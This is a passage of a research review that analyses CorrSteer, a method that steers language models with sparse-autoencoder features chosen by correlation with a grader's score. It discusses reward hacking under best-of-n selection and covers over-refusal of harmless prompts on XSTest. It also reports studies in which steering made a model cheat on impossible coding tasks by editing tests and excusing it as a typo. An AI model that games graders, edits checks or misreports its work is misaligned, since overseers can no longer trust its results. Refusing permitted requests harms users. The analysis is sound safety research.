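They prove that for best-of-*n* and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A poor reward model can do harm from the start or only after a period of real improvement. A rise followed by a fall is the most dangerous pattern because early checks are encouraging.

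Yu, Wu and Block measured the effect with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They raised *n* to 512 and checked the selected answers against the correct ones. They also tested a remedy they call caution, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. This network's prediction error is large for unusual answers, where the reward model is less reliable, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

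| Test | Reward alone: best accuracy | Reward alone: accuracy at *n* = 512 | With caution: best accuracy | With caution: accuracy at *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The second network had trained only on GSM8K, so it is encouraging that it also helped on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks. On BBH-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer gave 22.1% at *n* = 512, far better than any selection that used the reward.

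Picking one of 512 answers conveys nine bits of information, since 2⁹ = 512. Doing this for each prompt was enough to reduce accuracy on BBH-Hard to a tenth of its peak. CorrSteer picks one of 16,384 features in a layer, which conveys 14 bits, so the number of bits alone is no reason to think its selection is safe.

However, best-of-*n* is more vulnerable than CorrSteer to one-off mistakes by the reward model. It selects an answer separately for each prompt, so a single wrong score can determine the choice. CorrSteer makes one selection for all prompts from thousands of scores, and one-off mistakes mostly cancel in the average. Consistent biases, such as scoring confident answers too highly, do not cancel, so CorrSteer is no less vulnerable to them than best-of-*n*.

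Khalaf and colleagues propose using a set of answers with both measured and true scores to find the threshold, then stopping there. Their theorem doesn't cover steering vectors, whose effects may not have a single turning point, but an operator could still try several steering coefficients and have a trusted grader score the answers from each.

MISVO combines both sources of risk because it adjusts its steering vectors and then returns the highest-scoring answer it sampled along the way. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rewards can make excessive steering worse by favouring answers that exploit the evaluator. Their penalty on changes to the token probabilities should help prevent strange text, as caution does. It would probably do less to prevent a confident tone, since a few ordinary words can make a hedged answer sound sure.

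### Is the risk smaller than in reinforcement learning?

There is a reasonable case that CorrSteer limits the risk of reward hacking, though some of the reasons are much stronger than others. CorrSteer does not explore, it adjusts few numbers, and it can only amplify behaviour that the model already has. People can also inspect the chosen features and switch the steering off.

The argument from exploration is the best of the five. Suppose a trick always fools the grader, ordinary answers pass half the time, and the model uses the trick in one answer in 1,000. If each round of reinforcement learning trains the model to imitate its own passing answers, the odds of the trick roughly double each time. After ten rounds, the model uses it in about half of its answers.

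CorrSteer would probably miss it. Let *f* be the share of answers that use the trick and *p* the overall pass rate. A feature that is active in exactly those answers has a correlation with passing of

*r* = √[*f*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *f*)*p*)]

With *f* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.5, the correlation is about 0.03, less than the 0.07 that one of 16,384 irrelevant features could reach by chance. The trick would have to appear in about 8% of answers for its feature to reach a correlation of 0.3. Even then, the feature's coefficient would be small, because it averages over all passing answers, most of which would not have used the trick.

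The protection disappears on hard tasks. If only 1% of answers pass and half of those use the trick, the correlation is 0.71, and the coefficient is half the feature's full strength. On an impossible task, every pass comes from a trick or a grading mistake. Outcome-correlated steering is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the unsteered model rarely solves legitimately, which are also the tasks where operators have the most reason to want improvement.

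**Few adjustable numbers.** Fourteen bits cannot store a table of answers or a program that searches a computer's memory. But a short instruction can have large effects on a model that already knows a lot. CorrSteer-A makes 25 choices of 14 bits in Gemma-2 2B, or 350 bits before counting the coefficients. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used less. They trained only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. (They also report a jump from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, but elsewhere they list the untrained model at 88.2% on that test, so the average is the safer figure.)

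Constant vectors can also carry over a reward's side effects. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze image generators and fitted steering vectors, the same for every prompt, to imitate versions of those generators tuned with reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in six models. In one model tuned to score highly on a predictor of human preferences, tuning cut a measure of colour variation to 55.0% of its original value, and steering cut it to 54.2%. Both also reduced the variety of images for a given prompt to about 52%.

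Meral and colleagues fitted these vectors with gradients. They also tried a simpler method, averaging the difference in activations between the tuned and original models, which is closer to what CorrSteer does. Averaging recovered 61% to 79% of the gain on the image models tuned for human preference scores, but only 22% on writing requested text in the image and 12% on placing the right objects. If the same holds in language models, averages will capture a general style more easily than a specific skill. Steering would then have a smaller total effect, but the remaining effect would be mostly on features like a confident tone. This evidence is indirect because they did not compare successes with failures when averaging.

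Cho and colleagues take the very small changes on SimpleQA as a sign that steering amplifies existing behaviour and adds no new knowledge. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes this as a widely held view of steering vectors, but it is also a common view of reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors alone matched models trained with full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests, and the paper concludes that such training amplifies skills the model already had. If this is right, the limit applies to both methods and is not an advantage of steering.

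A model's existing behaviour includes behaviour it seldom shows. Meral and colleagues' vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning even on prompts where the original image model succeeded only 14.9% of the time.

Some existing behaviour is undesirable. In *Breaking Bad*, steering along the "going badly" direction raised or lowered the rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks, mainly by changing how long the model kept trying honest fixes. When it cheated, it edited the test and gave an excuse such as a typo. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), steering reduced detected reward hacking to zero on 64 problems, while keeping all twelve solutions that had passed the tests and adding two more passing solutions. Steering in the opposite direction increased hacking. Neither study chose its direction by correlation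 with the score, but both show that a vector can increase cheating without the model learning anything.

Reading the labels of 25 features is much easier than finding out what changed in billions of weights. A reviewer might well notice a feature labelled "confident assertions", but would still have to decide whether it belongs among the 25. It could look reasonable for a task on which good answers are usually direct. Labels for answer format or refusal, which Cho and colleagues also find, raise the same difficulty.

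Inspecting the grader may be more useful. *SteerRM* (2026) writes pairs of answers that differ only in surface format or style, finds the reward model's features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them during scoring. Even without an autoencoder, paired answers are a good test for bias in the grader. In the tone example, rewriting hedged answers confidently would raise their pass rate from 40% to 80%, so the operator would know about the bias before choosing any features.

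Removing the steering vector restores the model, but models trained on text it wrote while steered can still carry the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained "student" models on number sequences from a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction aligned with the steering vector, even when that vector was chosen at random. If a company steered a model with a tone feature and later trained another model on its answers, switching off the original vector would not remove the effect from the second model.

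Repeating the procedure weakens several of these protections. The steered model explores, writing answers that the original would rarely have written. Each round adds another 14 bits per choice. The coefficients can also grow without any new evidence. Suppose a feature has an average strength of *a* in successful answers, and steering raises its measured strength one for one. The first coefficient is *a*, so the average strength in the next round is 2*a*. If the operator adds each new vector to the old ones, the total goes from *a* to 3*a* to 7*a*, and keeps growing this way as long as the program selects that feature.

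Repetition can occasionally help. Once every answer in the tone example is confident, tone no longer varies, so it can't correlate with passing. The correlation between correctness and passing then rises from 0.41 to 0.5, and the program may select the correctness feature next. But this happens only because the grader has a single bias that steering can exhaust. If the grader had several biases, the program could keep selecting the features it favors for many rounds.

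### Does the model come to want the reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want rewards, although some worries about reward hacking rest on that assumption. In the reinforcement learning methods that Turner considers, such as REINFORCE, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. The robot would come to pursue reward itself only if thoughts about reward were among the computations that led to the reward.

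One objection is that training selects for models that get high rewards, so it should eventually produce models that aim for them. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies the reward. For example, if a robot is trained in a room where the bin is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. It is an open question which goal the robot ends up pursuing.

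A better objection comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong. His view is most convincing for systems that plan ahead by predicting how much reward each action will bring, since they search for reward by design. Turner has also conceded that language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be present for training to strengthen.

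Turner's description fits outcome-correlated steering even better than it fits reinforcement learning. The model never receives the score, so there is no reason to expect steering to create a desire for high scores. The concession about language models also applies. If a model passes more often when it considers how a grader will mark its work, a feature for such thoughts could rank high, and steering would strengthen it.

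None of this makes hacking less likely in the tone example, where the model is not trying to pass and simply sounds more confident. Turner distinguishes systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake from systems that find unintended ways to score well, and regards nearly all the reward hacking observed so far as the second kind. Best-of-*n* sampling is the clearest example, because accuracy collapses even though the model is unchanged. In both best-of-*n* sampling and CorrSteer-P, a program outside the model searches for higher scores, so monitoring the model for signs that it wants reward would not detect that search.

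## Steering experiments: what improved, what failed and which features were chosen

CorrSteer improved scores most clearly on tests where a general change in how the model answers, such as writing only a letter or refusing more often, is enough to raise the score. It barely changed factual recall and could ruin long calculations. Cho and colleagues tested it on two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, without steering and with CorrSteer-A, the variant that adds one feature in each layer.

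| Benchmark | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, CorrSteer-A | LLaMA, unsteered | LLaMA, CorrSteer-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 30.9 ± 0.2 | 32.1 | 34.7 |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | 59.5 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | 75.4 | 76.5 ± 0.2 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| SimpleQA | 3.8 | 3.7 ± 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench | 46.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 0.7 | 17.9 |
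| XSTest | 86.3 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 61.3 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | – | – |

The Gemma figures are averages over five runs, or three for GSM8K, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across runs. The LLaMA figures don't include a measure of spread.

One collapsed run probably lowered the GSM8K average, and it may account for the whole drop. Two runs near 54% and one near 12% would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. The more conservative variants, CorrSteer-S (53.6%) and CorrSteer-P (53.1%), did not collapse, but they didn't improve the score either.

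On HarmBench, CorrSteer-S left the refusal rate at 46.6%, even though it steers with the feature most correlated with refusing. CorrSteer-P averaged 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points. The data split leaves only about 12 validation requests for its pruning step, so one extra refusal is enough to keep a feature.

On LLaMA-3.1 8B, the MMLU gain is too small to distinguish from luck. CorrSteer-A corrected 299 wrong answers but made 264 right answers wrong. If steering had flipped those 563 answers in random directions, a gap of 35 or more would appear about 15% of the time. The gain on BBQ questions whose text does not contain the answer is much less likely to be luck, because steering improved 599 answers and made only 15 worse.

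### Side effects compared with fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the same samples and compared side effect ratios, the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong.

| Benchmark | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The MMLU result is impressive. CorrSteer-A corrected 697 answers and spoiled 182, while fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and spoiled 1,108. Both had a net gain of about 510 correct answers, but steering spoiled about a sixth as many. An earlier version of the paper claims "substantially lower" ratios than fine-tuning across tasks, but the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K results don't support this. On MMLU-Pro the ratios are nearly equal, and fine-tuning reached 35.3% accuracy against 30.9% for CorrSteer-A. On GSM8K CorrSteer-A has the worse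 ratio, even though fine-tuning was a weak baseline that lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 47.0%.

Part of the advantage on MMLU may come from how the grader treats badly formatted answers. An answer without a valid letter already scores 0, so fixing its format can raise the score but not lower it. A method that mostly fixes format will therefore have a low side effect ratio. On MMLU-Pro, Cho and colleagues made the model choose a valid letter with and without steering, so steering could not gain by fixing format, and the ratio doubled.

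The ratio also covers less than its name suggests. It includes only answers from the benchmark that the steering targets, so it would not show damage to other abilities. Cho and colleagues nevertheless describe it in their summary for lay readers as counting changes to "unrelated answers".

### How much of the MMLU gain is format?

Unsteered Gemma-2 2B sometimes answers an MMLU question with an asterisk or a space. A program can prevent this without any steering by letting the model choose only among A, B, C and D. That alone gives 55.39%, almost the same as CorrSteer-A's average of 55.48%. Several quite different changes end up in the same place:

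| Change to Gemma-2 2B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Forcing a valid letter, no steering | 55.4% |
| CorrSteer-A | 55.5% |
| CorrSteer-A without features labelled as formatting | 55.1% |
| Adding the average difference between right and wrong answers | 55.1% |
| Steering at one layer, plus the autoencoder's constant offset | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% |
| Control Reinforcement Learning, average of three runs | 55.4% |

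The simplest explanation is that each of these changes gets the model to write a letter and does little else. The autoencoder's offset is especially informative because it does not depend on the scores. Cho and colleagues suggest that it enlarges the residual stream, which makes the model follow the required format more closely.

They argue that CorrSteer does more than this. In one run it reached 56.32%, nearly a point above the forced-letter result, but its average over five runs is only 0.09 points above that result.

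Their second argument is based on the feature labels. They dropped the 11 features whose labels mention punctuation, code or other structure, and steered with the remaining 14, whose labels mention subjects such as medicine, research and chemistry. Accuracy was 55.12%, which preserves 89% of the gain. But a medical label doesn't guarantee a medical effect, and 55.12% is still slightly below the accuracy of the unsteered model when it is forced to answer with a letter. The model was free to write anything in this experiment, so the 14 features may have raised the score by helping it write a letter.

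The informative test compares accuracy with and without steering when the model must answer with a letter, as Cho and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro. Steering raised accuracy from 14.00% to 17.56% when the model could write anything, but only from 30.30% to 31.00% when it had to choose one of the ten letters, a gain about four fifths smaller.

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and colleagues compared their token-by-token policy with forcing the unsteered model to answer with a letter. Forcing a letter raised the model's MMLU score from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the policy reached 55.55%. The difference of 0.36 points is about 50 of MMLU's 14,000 questions. The 55.55% appears to come from a single run, and using the three-run average of 55.37% would halve the difference to 0.18 points. The policy also added 0.4 points on top of fine-tuning, so it is plausible that it has a small benefit beyond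 correcting the answer format.

The best evidence that steering can do more than fix answer format comes from LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. CorrSteer-P raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 35.1%, correcting 103 answers but making 40 correct ones wrong. If Cho and colleagues forced the model to answer with a letter here too, as they did with Gemma-2 2B, format cannot explain the gain. The model may have become better at the questions, or steering may have corrected a bad habit, such as favouring some of the ten answer letters.

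In each of seven LLaMA layers, one feature ranks first for MMLU, for MMLU-Pro and for BBQ questions with the answer in the text. One of these features is labelled "monetary amounts or financial figures". We would not expect a feature that represents knowledge of chemistry to rank first on questions about social stereotypes. These features more likely track something common to multiple-choice tests, such as how the model commits to a letter or how sure it is. Cho and colleagues also found that feature sets transfer poorly between tasks unless the tasks share a format.

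### Refusals and safety

The HarmBench gain varied across experiments. Refusals rose from 46.6% to 73.8% in the five-run average, from 44.6% to 67.5% in an experiment on pooling, and from 46.4% to 60.4% in an experiment on steering strength. The strength experiment is the most useful because it also includes harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

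| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused | Average handled correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 72.6% | 52.3% |
| 1 (normal) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 69.2% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 50.5% | 49.9% |

The fourth column, calculated from the second and third, averages the share of harmful requests the model refused and the share of harmless prompts it didn't refuse.

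At normal strength, the steered model refuses 39 more of the 280 harmful requests (14 percentage points) and 33 more of the 169 harmless prompts (20 points). Yet Cho and colleagues write that XSTest confirms there is no "excessive over-refusal", and they describe the gain as a targeted safety improvement. The low refusal rate of 2.4% on harmless prompts is the unsteered model's. Elsewhere they say that the HarmBench gains come from increased refusal, which fits the table better.

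They also call normal strength Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on another. Half strength is Pareto-optimal too, and it produces more than half of the extra refusals with about a third of the extra over-refusal.

CorrSteer's experiments come closest to reward hacking between half and normal strength, where the score used to select the features keeps rising while the average rate of correct handling across harmful and harmless prompts falls. Khalaf and colleagues' hacking threshold describes the same pattern. The comparison depends on weighting the two kinds of prompt equally, though, and XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately misleading. A company whose users mostly send ordinary questions might see far fewer mistaken refusals, and someone who cares only about stopping harmful answers could still prefer the steered model.

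At double strength the model collapses, and refusals drop to 7.5% on harmful requests and from 36.7% to 6.5% on harmless prompts. The drop on harmless prompts would look like a great improvement if viewed alone. MMLU falls by only a little over two points, probably because the model writes a single token there, so errors cannot accumulate. The policy in *Control Reinforcement Learning* also has a limited useful range. At layer 24, its MMLU accuracy was 53.2% with a coefficient of 10, peaked at 55.4% with 50 and fell back to 52.3% with 100.

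In an earlier paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features that control refusal. This made a model harder to trick into harmful answers, including over several turns of conversation, but it also lowered performance on a range of benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe. CorrSteer's MMLU score barely changed at normal strength, which is encouraging by comparison, but one benchmark with one-token answers is limited evidence.

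### Which features received the credit

Results on HarmBench depended heavily on how the program pools a feature's activity over an answer. In the pooling experiment, the unsteered model refused 44.6% of requests. Max-pooling raised this to 67.5%, and mean-pooling reduced it to zero. Cho and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes brief signals. But dilution alone would only weaken the steering, which should leave refusals near 44.6%. Mean-pooling must therefore have selected features, or combinations of features, that actively lowered the refusal rate.

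With mean-pooling, the XSTest score fell to 53.65%, or 169 out of 315, which is exactly the proportion of XSTest prompts that are safe. Most likely, the grader detected no refusals, so it passed every safe prompt and failed every unsafe one. The model may have complied with everything, or it may have written nonsense, which a grader that only looks for refusals would pass as a proper response to a safe prompt.

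Max-pooling works better, but some of the features it selects for HarmBench have labels that seem unrelated to refusing. In Gemma-2 2B, the layer 1 feature has a label about semicolons, and the layer 22 feature has a label about food and culinary experiences. The food feature's correlation with refusing is 0.746, higher than the 0.711 of the layer 25 feature labelled "negative sentiments or refusals".

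Other selected features have labels about the verb "to be", first-person pronouns and statements of identity. Refusals often begin with words like "I am unable to", so these features may be active because the model has started to refuse. They would then still correlate with the score, but as an effect of the refusal rather than its cause. Amplifying them could still produce refusals by making those opening words more likely, but it could also do so on harmless prompts, as happened in the strength experiment.

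The labels are machine-written, though, and the food feature may do something in refusals that its label misses. A strange label is no better evidence of a feature's effect than a sensible one. Cho and colleagues say in their lay summary that the chosen features are mostly semantic concepts that people can read, though for MMLU they count 14 of the 25 features as semantic.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* provides a more direct test of labels, because it records which feature the policy amplified at each token. Amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led to the right answer in a problem about speed. On GSM8K, a feature for the word "vice" appeared in 11 answers that steering corrected and 4 that it spoiled, while one labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" appeared in 1 corrected answer and 10 spoiled ones. Another feature with a similar label appeared in 11 corrected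 answers and 5 spoiled ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that labels have limited value for predicting the effect of steering.

The counts also don't identify which features caused a correction. An answer to a GSM8K problem contains many steered tokens, and every feature the policy used in a corrected answer gets credit for the correction. With thousands of features, some counts will also be lopsided by chance.

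### Steering one token at a time

If different steps of a GSM8K solution need different steering, a method that chooses a feature for each token should do better than CorrSteer. The policy in *Control Reinforcement Learning* chooses features this way and gained the 1.0 point mentioned earlier, while CorrSteer-S, which adds a single constant feature, lost 0.8 points. The policy's advantage over CorrSteer-A, which averaged 40.3%, is much larger, but that comparison is less fair because CorrSteer-A steers 25 layers and the policy steers one.

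That difference is consistent with a benefit from timing but doesn't isolate it, because the policy also learned from the effects of its own steering, and its best layer was chosen using validation questions. Testing timing alone would require comparing the same feature added at selected tokens and at every token.

The value network that predicts the policy's reward gives some evidence about when in an answer the reward becomes predictable. Its predictions for right and wrong GSM8K answers began to separate after about 200 tokens, and its predictions for answers that steering corrected rose at around 400 tokens. On MMLU, where an answer is one token, the same kind of network could barely distinguish the answers that steering corrected from those it made wrong.

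### What the random-feature control shows

Steering Gemma-2 2B with random features, using the same number per layer as CorrSteer-A, cut its MMLU accuracy to 6.3%, about the same as with shuffled scores. Cho and colleagues conclude that selecting features by correlation is essential.

The collapse is suspiciously large. Most autoencoder features are inactive in most answers, so a typical random feature has an average strength close to zero, and adding it with the coefficient from CorrSteer's usual formula would have changed very little. The control probably pushed many of these features far beyond their normal strength. If so, it would show that strong pushes in arbitrary directions break the model, which would be true whether or not correlation is a good way to choose features. Subtracting features can be just as destructive. When Cho and colleagues subtracted the negatively correlated features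 in every layer, accuracy on BBQ questions with the answer in the text fell from 75.4% to 12.2%.

A better control would use features that are about as active as the selected ones but unrelated to the score. *Control Reinforcement Learning* includes something closer to this, with a single feature amplified at one layer:

| Feature amplified | BBQ, answer not in the text | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
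| None | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| Random | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| Random, from those already active in the answer | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| Most active | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| Chosen by the policy | 65.9% | 49.1% |

The choice of feature matters on BBQ, because only the learned policy improves the score. On HarmBench, a random feature achieves half of the learned policy's gain, and amplifying the most active feature achieves 86% of it, so there is little sign that refusals increase because the policy finds the right feature. Even the learned policy's gain of 7.7 points is uncertain, because the unsteered HarmBench score has a standard deviation of 9 points between runs.

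Steering more layers had a larger effect. A variant with one policy shared across all layers raised HarmBench refusals from 44.6% to 71.4% in a single run, compared with 50.3% for the one-layer version. In CorrSteer, the all-layer variant also had a larger effect than the one-feature variant. HarmBench scores may depend mostly on steering strongly enough in roughly suitable directions.

### Bias, and reversing the label

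When the text of a BBQ question does not contain the answer, the right option is always the one stating that the answer cannot be determined. A general preference for that option can therefore only raise the score on these questions, and CorrSteer-S and CorrSteer-P changed no right answers to wrong ones on Gemma-2 2B. The same preference would cause errors on questions whose text gives the answer. Cho and colleagues selected a separate set of features for those questions, so the two results do not show that one steered model handles both kinds of question well.

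They tested the role of the label more directly with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on a dataset of texts about social groups. They selected features that correlated with stereotyped or unstereotyped text, and a classifier scored the steered model's output. Higher numbers mean fairer text in the first column of scores and more biased text in the second. The groups are ordered by how much fairness improved.

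| Group | Fairness, before and after steering | Bias, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.125 to 0.732 | 0.937 to 0.945 |
| Religion | 0.109 to 0.655 | 0.945 to 0.928 |
| Profession | 0.128 to 0.625 | 0.890 to 0.921 |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.091 to 0.561 | 0.941 to 0.882 |
| Race | 0.308 to 0.769 | 0.846 to 0.846 |
| Gender | 0.177 to 0.616 | 0.897 to 0.922 |

Steering towards fairness had a large effect in all six categories. Steering towards bias raised the score in three, lowered it in two and left one unchanged. Cho and colleagues nevertheless write that the method can amplify bias in every category, citing a rise in gender bias "from 0.177 to 0.922". The 0.177 comes from the fairness column, and the bias score rose from 0.897 to 0.922.

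The starting bias scores were already close to the maximum, so the small changes do not show that bias is hard to amplify. The procedure is not specific to fairness, and swapping the labels selects features for the opposite goal. The fairness gains are also uncertain because the score comes from a classifier, which might rate text that GPT-2 has garbled as free of stereotypes.

### Small models and short answers

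Half of the tests in the main results require only a one-token answer, and none involves writing and running programs, using tools or working on a task for hours. Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B are also far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which rarely get a multiple-choice question wrong by writing an asterisk instead of an answer. If CorrSteer's gain on MMLU comes mostly from correcting the answer format, a more capable model would gain little from it.

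These tests are also poorly suited to detecting cheating, because an answer key gives a small model almost nothing to exploit apart from lucky guesses. The absence of obvious tricks on MMLU or GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about a capable model whose grader runs a program's tests or relies on another model's judgement. HarmBench's refusal classifier is easier to satisfy in the wrong way, and the unwanted behaviour appeared there.

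### Tests by other groups

No one seems to have independently replicated the main results. In the nearest attempt, Miao and colleagues applied CorrSteer to DeepSeek-7B-Chat and got 51.0% on MMLU questions, the same as without steering. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy barely changed, from 22.12% to 22.01%. They always took the option with the highest probability as the answer, so better formatting could not raise the score. An unchanged score is therefore what one would expect if formatting explains most of the gain on Gemma-2 2B.

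Other explanations remain possible. They used a different model and trained their own autoencoders, which may have been worse than the published ones. They were also presenting a competing method, CORAL, which reached 54.0%. In another test, they took 300 features chosen partly for their correlation with correctness and removed them one at a time, and accuracy and confidence barely changed. Steering with the 128 features that seemed most useful in that test lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

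*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* supports its criticism of ranking with experiments across several steering methods and tasks. The features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features that resembled the direction found by a probe tended to be about equally effective.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) made the most detailed outside use of CorrSteer's features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, which studies how the features combine. They used 16 features that Cho and colleagues had published for LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, with the published coefficients. They steered the model with 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions, counting the most likely of the ten answer letters as the model's answer. They then used the results from half of the combinations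 to predict those from the other half.

Predicting the accuracy of a combination of features by adding up a fixed effect for each feature left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including an extra effect for each pair of features reduced that to 39% and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the remaining variation may come from a few questions that happen to flip between right and wrong.

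Ma and colleagues found much simpler behaviour when they removed features that were naturally active at a single layer. Adding up the individual effects typically left 2% to 8% of the variation unexplained. Their experiment measured the model's preference for particular words instead of counting right answers, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the result is a problem for CorrSteer-P, which tests features one at a time and then adds all the ones that pass.

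## Intervention experiments: features that predict success and features that cause it

A feature that predicts success may have little effect on a model's answers, and a feature that does affect them may make them worse. Researchers test a feature's effect by removing it (subtracting its contribution from the activations) or by amplifying it, as CorrSteer does. In most of these experiments, intervening on predictive features corrected few errors, although some small groups of features had large effects.

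### How often predictive features change answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers in two small Google models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers trained on the features separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. But many features tracked the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the letter of the right answer. The researchers removed these, along with features that were almost always active or had support from only one dataset, which left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. They narrowed these to 55 and changed each one separately, on questions where it was strongly active.

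On wrongly answered questions, 0.189% of edits to the chosen features at the question or option tokens produced the right answer, about three times the 0.058% for random active features. Edits to the chosen features also did about as much harm as good, since 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. Features chosen by another method, HalluSAE, moved the model's preference between right and wrong answers more than ten times as far when edited at the prompt's last token, but they did not detectably correct more errors, and 95.5% of them failed the filter for format and wording.

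Miao and colleagues also found tiny effects when they removed correctness features one at a time, with the gap between confidence and accuracy changing by only 0.0125 percentage points on average. Their ranking of the features may therefore have been mostly noise, which could explain why steering with the top-ranked ones did not help.

A feature can matter even if removing it changes little, because a network may be able to reach the same answer in several ways. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on completing sentences with the right name. Removing a feature linked to one name noticeably weakened the model's preference for that name and had almost no effect on other names. Yet with fifteen such features removed together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

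Other features are much harder to replace. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined features that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions the model had previously answered correctly, while removing similarly active random features left it at 93.6%. Whether the model has a substitute for a token's feature can also depend on the family of autoencoders used, according to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). An operator who switches autoencoders therefore has to repeat the tests.

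An intervention may have a strong effect without being useful. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to judge them incorrectly. A probe classified the statements as true or false from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many of the model's answers flipped between "true" and "false".

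| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Close to the probe's direction, and with a strong gradient effect on the output | 12.1% |
| Contributing most to the probe's reading, given how active they are | 17.6% |

Selecting features by activity as well as direction nearly tripled the number of flips compared with direction alone. That is mildly encouraging for CorrSteer, which also selects features by their activity. But the model was saying "false" more often, not correcting its mistakes. On 800 statements, removing the features in the third row changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. On a test where most statements were false, a grader would have recorded the same change as an improvement.

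### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain part of the gap between prediction and effect by separating features that respond to text from features that produce it. They start with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would most promote if it went straight to the model's final step. For a feature about hair, the list includes "hair" and "hairs". The input score compares the list with the text that activates the feature:

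input score = share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list

For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then look at the probability *p* and the rank of the best-placed token on the list. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens,

*P* = (1 − rank/*V*) × *p*

output score = *P* with amplification − *P* without it

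If amplification raises "hair" from very unlikely to the top-ranked token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", so it had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it heavily, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A hair feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

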